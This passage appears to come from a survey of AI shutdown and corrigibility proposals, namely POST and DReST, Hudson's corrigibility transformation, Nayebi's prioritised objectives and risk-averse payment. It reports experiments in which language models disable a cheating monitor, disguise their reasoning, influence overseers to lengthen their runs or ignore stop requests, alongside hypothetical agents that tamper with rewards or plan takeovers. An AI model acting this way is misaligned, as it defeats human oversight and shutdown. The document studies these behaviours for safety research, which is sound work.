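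Some philosophers consider such rules irrational, because what an agent prefers now shouldn't depend on what it refused earlier. Thornley answers that this hardly matters to an engineer. If trainers can teach an agent to make a plan and stick to it, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences. This seems right as far as it goes, since such an agent loses nothing by leaving gaps in its preferences, even if philosophers consider it irrational.

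### Whether an agent would close its own gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a different objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change, and argue that the members would benefit from making deals in advance. With enough deals, the committee behaves as if it had a complete ranking. An agent might therefore complete its preferences even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

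The argument carries over to run lengths. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow decides which choice the agent faces. On heads, it chooses between a short run with 50 clips and a long run with 90. On tails, it chooses between the same short run and a long run with 110. It can decide at random when the time comes, or commit today to taking the short run on heads and the long run on tails:

| Policy | Short run, 50 clips | Long run, 90 clips | Long run, 110 clips |
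|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random each time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Commit in advance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both policies give a long run half the time, but the commitment raises the average long run from 100 clips to 110, so Neutrality favours the commitment. An agent that keeps it behaves as though it ranked the short run above a long run with 90 clips and below one with 110, which is the comparison POST was supposed to rule out.

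So the pressure that Wentworth and Lorell describe can come from the POST agent's own preferences. The agent ties the length of its run to its luck, as it did with the arm and the coin, but this doesn't give it a general wish to keep running, since the chance of a long run hasn't changed. It would end runs that were going badly and prolong runs that were going well, and people might want to stop a run that is going well by the agent's standards. How serious this is depends on how much the agent must give up to make and keep such commitments. Neutrality doesn't require them if they leave the agent with fewer clips in short runs.

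The money pump is a weak objection to other departures from expected utility. It works against agents that forget what they have turned down, but a satisficer or quantilizer could also avoid it by following a rule about its past choices. A quantilizer will often pick a plan that scores worse than another available plan, but the loss is in proxy utility, which its designers chose not to trust fully. The bargaining argument is more of a threat to these designs. Even an agent that can't be exploited has a reason to stop violating the axioms if it would do better, by its own standards, by binding itself to act more like a maximiser. This was true of Sally, the satisficer on the game show. Successors that aren't quantilizers may also score better on a quantilizer's proxy utility.

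### Training an agent to choose run lengths at random

Standard reinforcement learning tends to produce complete preferences. In a Markov decision process, the agent always knows which state it is in, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic. An agent trained to follow that policy always picks the same run length in the same situation. Trainers have to hide some information from the agent to get it to choose randomly.

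Thornley proposed giving an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent plays the same small environment many times and can neither see nor remember which lengths it chose before. It therefore can't alternate between short and long runs, so the best it can do is choose at random. This lack of memory need not conflict with the defence against money pumps, which requires the agent to remember the options it refused within a run but not the lengths of earlier runs.

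The method's name is Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. When the agent collects a coin in its *i*th run, it receives:

reward = *λ*<sup>*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c* / *m*

*c* is the value of the coin and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so a run that collects the maximum earns 1 before the discount. The discount depends on *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, on *n*, the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and on *k*, the number of lengths available. If the agent has chosen this length in exactly 1/*k* of its earlier runs, the exponent is 0 and the reward is unchanged.

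With *λ* = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long length in each of its first four runs has its next reward multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses long again, and by 1.23 if it switches to short. Over 32 perfect runs, an agent that always chooses the same length averages a reward of about 0.50 per run, while one that tosses a fair coin each time averages about 1.02.

Dividing by *m* matters as much as the discount. An agent that collects all 100 coins available in a long run earns no more reward than one that collects both coins available in a short run. The agent therefore learns to do well within each length without learning to favour longer runs.

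### Tests in gridworlds

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried DReST on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins. The agents learned to choose run lengths at random and to collect coins effectively within each length. These agents were tabular, meaning they stored a separate policy entry for each situation, so the results don't show how DReST works with neural networks.

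In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and tested them on grids that were not used in training. Each grid has a default number of steps before shutdown and a button that adds more. In one example, the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing the button gives it a third step, enough to reach a coin worth 4.

The researchers measured two things. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps, and averaged five training runs of each:

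| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A neutrality of 0.747 is about what an agent would score if it chose one length 79% of the time in every grid, which is some way from an even choice. This may still be enough, because Thornley's argument requires only that the agent choose at random to some degree.

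Cullen and colleagues had not expected DReST to improve usefulness, but they report gains of 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C, although the A2C gain is 17% when calculated from their averages. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids. They had also worried that DReST would slow training, since it makes the agent repeat each grid 32 times, but the DReST agents overtook the others on new grids within 10 million steps.

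### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the coin problem. On 1,000 new versions, a model trained with the ordinary reward always chose the best long run. The DReST model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never took a smaller coin than it could have had.

These problems test POST, but what matters for shutdown is whether a model gives something up to influence how long it runs. In 100 further prompts, a model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary model did this 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. Neutrality implies 0%, and 47% is about what one would expect from a model that had only learned to choose by coin toss.

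The later experiments in *Towards shutdownable agents* can tell these explanations apart. They used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 2,048 training prompts from 40 kinds of task. Every training prompt offered runs of definite length. The test then used 500 prompts in which the model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length, as in Thornley's example with the clips. The researchers read off the probability that each model gave to each answer:

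| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

A model that had only become more random would have moved towards 0.5. Qwen went past 0.5, and Llama started below 0.5 and moved further from it. This supports Thornley's prediction that training on definite runs will carry over to gambles.

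It doesn't produce the reliable behaviour his argument describes. The trained models would almost never influence their shutdown in this test if a developer always used their most likely answer. With ordinary sampling, Qwen would do so about 30% of the time, and the chance of it doing so at least once in ten independent opportunities would be about 97%.

Three control tests with 200 prompts each checked whether the models were responding to how influencing shutdown affected their score. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when that raised its score at every length, was close to indifferent when it made no difference, and weakly avoided it when it lowered the score. Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised its score at every length. This means the training taught Llama something other than Neutrality, perhaps a dislike of anything that resembles tampering.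 Thornley doubts that trainers can rely on such an aversion, even though it may sound safer.

All these prompts described a choice and its scores in words, and the models had no task of their own to protect. The researchers plan to test agents that use computers, and to compare how well POST and other safety conditions hold in unfamiliar situations. That comparison matters because POST is a useful backstop only if it still holds when other training fails.

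### The safety tax

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that POST makes agents safe by making them worse at their work. He calls this loss of performance a safety tax. He compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a POST agent does as well as possible at each run length and ignores that it could have had a longer run.

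In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, and an agent that presses it half the time averages 3. Both have a perfect usefulness score because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. If the coin worth 4 were worth 100 instead, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the coins available in the longer run increase in value. With two equally likely lengths, the loss approaches half of what the agent could have collected, and with ten it could approach nine tenths.

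The gains in usefulness on new grids don't resolve this. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. The ordinary measure would be the expected number of coins, but an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer runs, which POST forbids.

Thornley's 2025 paper replies to the charge of bad reasoning with a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You would rather keep the $10 whether or not you come back to a smashed windscreen, but you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. This argument assumes that you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

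That defends the agent's consistency, but the designers may still want the longer run. Thornley argues that they will lose less than the gridworlds suggest. A deployed agent chooses between lotteries, so it won't toss a coin over how long to run. He shows that, under some further conditions, it maximises expected utility while treating the chances of the different run lengths as fixed. Such an agent can still invest. In one of his examples, it can add $1 to its user's account now, or add nothing now and $3 later, and there is a 1% chance that it will be shut down before then. Treating that chance as fixed, it compares expected amounts of $1 and $2.97, so it invests.

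A neutral agent won't give up anything to stay switched on, even when everybody would want it to. Suppose the two options in Thornley's table were working straight through and stopping to charge a battery. The agent would work straight through and make 1.2 clips on average instead of 1.8, a third fewer. Designers might avoid some of this loss by counting a run as over only when a person ends it. The agent would then have reason to prevent a flat battery, because it would be an unproductive stretch within a longer run.

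More generally, Thorstad argues that the tax is justified only if agents would otherwise resist shutdown in dangerous situations, and he thinks the evidence for this is thin. Recent tests leave the matter open. In replays of real developers' conversations, Biyani and colleagues recorded no non-compliance from four of seven models, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of direct requests to stop. But the models in those tests had to end the session themselves, which POST gives an agent no reason to do. POST protects against agents that would go out of their way to keep people from using a shutdown switch, and developers bear the tax in every run, including those in which nobody wants to use the switch.

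## Keeping maximisation and changing the utility function

Designers who adopt Thornley's proposal give up, in every run, some of what a maximiser could do for them. Some researchers think this sacrifice is unnecessary. The 2015 results show that particular ways of combining two utility functions fail, but they leave open whether some other utility function would work.

If a utility function can make a maximiser accept shutdown, this approach has advantages over a milder decision rule. The maximiser would have a reason to keep that utility function and pass it on to any successors it builds. A quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that quantilize, and an agent with gaps in its preferences may have a reason to fill them. The maximiser's safety also wouldn't depend on how hard it searches for a good plan, so designers could give it difficult tasks.

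Recent proposals change what the agent gets utility for, how it ranks its objectives, or how much it values large amounts of resources.

### The corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson describes a procedure that turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates. An update is a change to the agent's goal that people send through a designated channel, and a shutdown counts as one. The procedure has three steps:

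1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every action then has two versions, one that refuses any update that arrives and one that accepts it.
2. For each action, predict the total reward that the original goal would earn if the agent took that action and refused updates.
3. Pay the agent this predicted amount as soon as it chooses the action, whichever version it chooses, and add a small bonus *δ* if it chooses to accept updates. The agent cares only about this immediate payment.

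Write *Q(a, refuse)* for the prediction. The new reward is then:

reward for *a* while refusing = *Q(a, refuse)*

reward for *a* while accepting = *Q(a, refuse)* + *δ*

Suppose the factory agent makes 100 clips in a normal run and none if people switch it off, which has a probability of 0.5. Disabling the switch takes effort worth 2 clips. With these invented numbers and a bonus of 1, the choices are:

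| Action | Updates | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Work | accept | 50 | 101 |
| Disable the switch, then work | refuse | 98 | 98 |
| Disable the switch, then work | accept | 98 | 99 |

Under the original goal, the agent works and refuses to shut down. If the designers only banned refusals, it would disable the switch, because that yields 98 clips instead of 50. Under the new goal, it works and accepts shutdown. Because refusing loses no clips, disabling the switch would waste 2, and the predictions make this true even for an agent that never refuses.

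The bonus is easier to set than a fixed reward for shutting down. The agent gets it for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives. It therefore gains nothing by causing an update, and any positive bonus works.

The transformation also avoids managing the news, which led the agent with utility indifference to build an arm that pressed its button if a coin landed tails. Hudson's predictions depend on the agent's refusal, which isn't evidence about the coin. An agent that refuses updates expects 5 points whether or not it builds the arm, so it has a reason not to build it if doing so would lose even a fraction of a point.

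Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, in the sense that the agent would choose the same actions if its goal were certain to survive every update. Until the first update request, the agent also serves the original goal as well as the original agent would. This requires that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The agent also lets people interrupt an action halfway, and it has no reason to tamper with its reward, because it receives the reward before the action can change anything.

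Koen Holtman built a corrigible maximiser in 2019. In a 2020 paper, he proposed adding a term to the utility function that cancels the expected effect of an update, an idea close to utility indifference. Hudson objects that this has much the same restriction as earlier work on interruptible agents, which applies only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. A capable agent would probably model both, and the transformation allows for this.

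### Limits of the transformation

The transformed agent takes the same actions as a maximiser that can refuse updates without giving anything up. In the original factory example, it would still seize factories, though it would have no reason to sacrifice anything to disable the designated off-switch. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do great damage before anyone asks it to stop.

People would also have to use a designated channel. If they tried to stop the factory agent by cutting its power, and the power supply wasn't a designated channel, the agent would have the usual reasons to prevent them. The new goal also doesn't discourage the agent from blocking a designated channel when it loses nothing by doing so, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that the agent always loses at least a little by blocking one.

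Refusing must also carry no penalty in practice. If people would respond to a refusal by sending engineers to dismantle the machines, the prediction would include this, and preventing the request could again be worth 2 clips. Designers need either an environment in which people would accept a refusal or predictions that assume they would.

These predictions are about a choice the agent will seldom make. Hudson suggests training a second output of the agent's network to make them. Both versions of an action have the same results when no update arrives, so the network can learn about both from most of its experience. The agent can also sometimes refuse updates early in training. A predictor rewarded for accuracy might steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. To prevent this, Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, with one's gain equal to the other's loss.

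The basic version doesn't solve the successor problem. The factory agent would still write software that ignores the button if that saved it a point, because the predictions assume that no update takes effect. In an extended version, the agent can also refuse updates to any agent it creates, and it receives a penalty larger than any possible gain for creating one that isn't corrigible. Hudson proves that this works if the designers have a complete list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. They don't have one, though Hudson suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

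The guarantee of undiminished performance is also weaker here, because the baseline is an agent that already faces the penalty. Measured by the original goal, the factory agent loses the point it could have saved.

### Tests of the transformation

Hudson first tested the transformation in a small grid. An agent crosses two tiles on its way to a target. Each tile sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time unless the agent has pressed a button that disables that tile. Only one tile is a designated channel. The agent is supposed to disable the other tile, go to the target, and stop if the designated tile sends a signal.

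Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times and tested it with the undesignated tile active and with that tile already disabled. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as the designated tile sends a signal. Agents with the ordinary reward accepted shutdown in 6% and 8%. Agents that couldn't refuse a signal disabled the designated tile in 63% and 80% of runs.

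Some agents got four times as much reward for shutting down as for reaching the target, yet they accepted shutdown in only 9% of runs. In theory they should have stepped back onto the tile until it sent a signal. They hadn't learned to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how a fully trained maximiser with that reward would behave.

In a second test, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit usually triggered a request to adopt a different goal. When fruit was scarce, the transformed agents accepted an update in 95% of runs, compared with 74% for agents with a large reward for accepting and 5% for agents with the ordinary reward.

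In the third test, three language models worked on coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code if it detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When Hudson reworded the goal to describe the transformation, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

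This is weak evidence for the transformation. The new wording told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor", so they may have produced the first result just by following instructions. It also left out an instruction not to get caught, which could explain much of the second result. The models cheated about as often as before. The theory predicts this because the transformation doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve.

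### Nayebi's impossibility result

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, combines several objectives instead of transforming one. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he starts with an agent that maximises a single stream of rewards and counts later rewards for less. Its environment has three special features:

- a shutdown action, after which the agent's reward is 0 forever;
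- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward;
- catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but which give the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi proves that no single reward stream can meet all five desiderata across the class of environments with these features. Suppose an ordinary step gives a reward of at most 1, tampering gives 2.1 on every later step, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. The total discounted reward is then at most 10 for ordinary work, about 19 for tampering and 0 for shutdown. The agent therefore tampers with its reward, and it would choose even a catastrophe over being shut down.

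The result depends heavily on the three features. It assumes that the designers have mistakenly rewarded catastrophes and the agent values a reward it has tampered with as much as any other. It applies only to agents that give later rewards some weight. Hudson's agent gives later rewards no weight, so the two results are compatible.

### Five objectives in strict priority

Nayebi's solution is to score five objectives separately, in this order of priority:

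| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for a person's decision, −1 for disabling the switch and acting, or for switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | A loss of up to 1 for changing the expected chance that the switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | A loss of up to 1, depending on how much the action changes a range of other measures |
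| The task | Between −*B* and *B* |

In an ordinary sum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a loss on deference. Under strict priority, the agent compares actions on deference first. It considers access to the switch only if they tie, then truthfulness only if they tie again, and so on down the list. No amount of task reward can therefore outweigh a violation.

Nayebi gets a similar effect from a weighted sum in which the weights are far enough apart. Suppose *B* is 1 and an irreversible action always loses at least 0.1 on impact. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet his conditions. An agent that disables the switch instead of waiting loses 2 × 34 = 68 on deference. It gains nothing on access to the switch and at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 2 on the task. These gains total at most 67, which is less than 68, so the agent waits.

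The argument works only if the task score has a limit. If the factory agent got a point for every clip, up to a million, some of the other weights would have to exceed 20 million.

When results are uncertain, a weighted sum only approximates strict priority. With the weights above, an agent would accept a 4% risk of saying something false in return for the largest possible gain on the task, because it would expect to lose 1.76 and gain 2. Under strict priority, it would accept no extra risk to do better on the task, so it might get very little done.

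The weighted scores add up to a single number, so Nayebi's agent is still an expected utility maximiser. It differs from the agents in his impossibility result mainly because it gets most of its utility from behaviour such as waiting for a decision, and very little from what it could gain by staying switched on.

### What Nayebi's guarantee assumes

Nayebi's exact guarantee covers a single round of a game in which the agent can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. He proves that the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact low, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. A person must therefore be available to approve or stop each action, which could be slow if the agent acts often.

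The agent defers even to a person who makes mistakes, but Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit on average, he assumes that the person always stops the agent when stopping looks better given the available information, and that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

The truthfulness score applies to each statement separately, so the factory agent would still score +1 if it told its managers about the extra clips from overtime but left out the injuries. Preventing this kind of manipulation would require a measure of what people come to believe, which is much harder to define.

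The agent also has to learn the scores accurately. Nayebi bounds the probability of failure when the learned scores are slightly wrong or the agent plans imperfectly. With the weights above, guaranteeing a failure probability below 1% requires a combined error below about 0.0009, on a scale of more than 100 points. Weights of 70, 50, 41, 40 and 1 raise this limit to about 0.017, but larger weights also magnify errors in the scores.

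Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, and bounds the probability of a violation. He also proves that no procedure can always determine whether a hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility. People can check this over a limited number of steps.

### Paying a risk-averse agent

Hudson and Nayebi try to remove the agent's incentive to resist. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill assume that this may fail. They suggest training agents to be risk-averse in resources, so that each further unit of money, compute or materials is worth less to an agent than the one before. People could then pay the agent enough that it prefers cooperating to resisting.

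Suppose an agent has goals that its developers didn't intend, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is proportional to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation worthwhile. A risk-averse agent would settle for far less. Thornley and MacAskill recommend this utility function:

*u(w)* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*αw*</sup>

Here *w* is the agent's wealth in dollars and *α* is its degree of risk aversion. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. If *α* is 0.01, then $100 gives a utility of 0.63, $394 gives 0.98, and all the resources in the universe give practically 1.

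A rebellion that succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing therefore has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Suppose people offer the agent *x* dollars for cooperating, and it puts the chance that they will pay at only 0.51. It prefers to cooperate if:

0.51 × (1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>) > 0.5

Dividing by 0.51 and rearranging gives:

*e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup> < 1/51

*x* > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.2

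So $394 is enough, however much the agent would gain from a takeover. If it values money a year from now 10% less than money today, people could offer it a wage of about 10 cents a day instead.

The utility function isn't enough by itself. Like the capped score that led the factory agent to plan E, it makes an agent look for the most reliable way to get a moderate amount, and the payment makes cooperation more reliable than rebellion.

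### When no payment is large enough

The same steps give a general formula. If *p* is the chance that people pay and *s* is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment has to exceed:

(1/*α*) × ln(*p* / (*p* − *s*))

For *α* = 0.01, this gives:

| Chance that the rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | $393 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | $81 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | $294 |
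| 0.9999 | 0.99995 | $990 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | no amount is enough |

The payment needed stays small even when a rebellion is nearly certain to succeed, as long as the agent is more confident of being paid than of succeeding. But if it is 99.99% sure of success, people would have to convince it that they are at least that likely to keep their promise. Otherwise, even a promise of the whole universe would be worth less to it than rebelling. Plan E has this chance of success, so the factory agent would be very hard to pay off.

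Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method won't restrain extremely powerful agents. They expect less powerful agents to come first, possibly the same agents at an earlier stage of training. These weaker agents would have to worry that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test. People could pay them to reveal their real goals or to help with safety research. The plan therefore depends on people making good use of that period before agents become too confident for payment to work.

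The deal is harder to make when the shutdown is permanent, because the agent will earn no more wages and so may have little to lose by resisting. People would have to promise to do something after the shutdown, such as spend money on the agent's goals, and the agent would have to believe them.

The proposal has an advantage over incomplete preferences, since the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Its choices between gambles also don't depend on its wealth, so it doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer. Some risk-averse agents would refuse one favourable bet but accept a long series of them, and might therefore decide to act as if they were risk-neutral. An agent with this utility function would refuse a whole series of independent bets if it would refuse each one on its own.

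### Too much risk aversion

If *α* is too high, an agent becomes even less interested in taking over but more interested in small thefts. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If *α* is 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. If *α* is 0.1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing about 0.63. The agent prefers stealing once *α* exceeds about 0.07.

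Designers have more room to make the agent less risk-averse. With an *α* of 0.000001, the agent is almost risk-neutral for sums around $1,000, but paying it about $3.94 million would still deter it from attempting a takeover with a 50% chance of success. This is a wage of roughly $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think could be affordable for a very capable agent.

### Risk aversion and benevolent goals

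A risk-averse agent with ambitious benevolent goals could be dangerous because its utility function is nearly flat for large gains but falls exponentially for losses. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an agent wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. A loss equivalent to 2,000 red paperclips has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain can have a utility above 1. The agent would therefore give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones.

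Now suppose the agent cares only about human welfare. If people asked it to do something that would almost certainly improve lives greatly but would slightly increase the chance of a hellish future, it might refuse. It might even try to make humanity extinct to rule out fates it considers worse.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment reduces the problem. An agent with some resources can make a catastrophe slightly less bad, and a very risk-averse agent values this almost as much as preventing one. If it is more than 50% sure that it could receive and spend its payment in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that it thinks double the risk. At 90%, it will tolerate a tenfold increase. But when the initial risk is tiny, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the agent would follow that instruction only if it were more than 99.9% sure.

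They therefore advise companies not to give agents with this kind of risk aversion the sole aim of maximising welfare, and to let respect for rules, laws and instructions constrain any concern for welfare. They note that companies already aim for agents that follow instructions within limits. For such an agent, a catastrophe would be a flagrant act of disobedience, and the best way to avoid it is to do as people ask.

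This is a reasonable answer for the agents that companies are trying to build, but the objection still applies to more ambitious ones. The answer also assumes that training instils the intended goal. If training produces a welfare maximiser by mistake, risk aversion could make the mistake worse.

### Training models to be risk-averse

Designers can safely offer an agent small gambles in training but not a real chance to take over the world, so the proposal depends on whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to very high ones. Thornley and several colleagues published a benchmark to test this in August 2026. The training questions offer prizes of up to $100, and the hardest test questions offer resources far beyond today's world economy. In each test question, a safe option stands for cooperating with people and a risky one for rebelling.

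Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option at the highest stakes about 2% of the time. Afterwards, the results were:

| Training method | Safe choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of risk-averse choices | 70% |
| Worked examples, including some with tied options | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity while it answers | 39% |

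Some of the caution clearly carried over, but the best models still chose the risky option about a third of the time, which the researchers acknowledge is far too often for a backstop against rebellion. The models were also choosing between imaginary sums. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying agents real money in training and letting them spend it, partly because a capable agent might see through a fake offer.

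In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil a general character trait instead of training models on the benchmark's own questions. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, then trained each of four models to respond as a copy of itself would with a description in the prompt. The character is meant to accept some gambles. It prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but it prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

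The two Gemma models learned to choose almost as their prompted copies did. The two Qwen models improved much less on the original benchmark but did well on versions with a different format, such as those that hid the choice inside a larger piece of work. On these versions, the best-trained copies of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark's questions. For the Gemma models, training on the benchmark's questions worked at least as well.

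The training had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models preferred immediate rewards over later ones more strongly than before. On questions about their own survival, the models' answers shifted in different directions, so learning to be cautious with resources didn't consistently weaken their preference for staying on.
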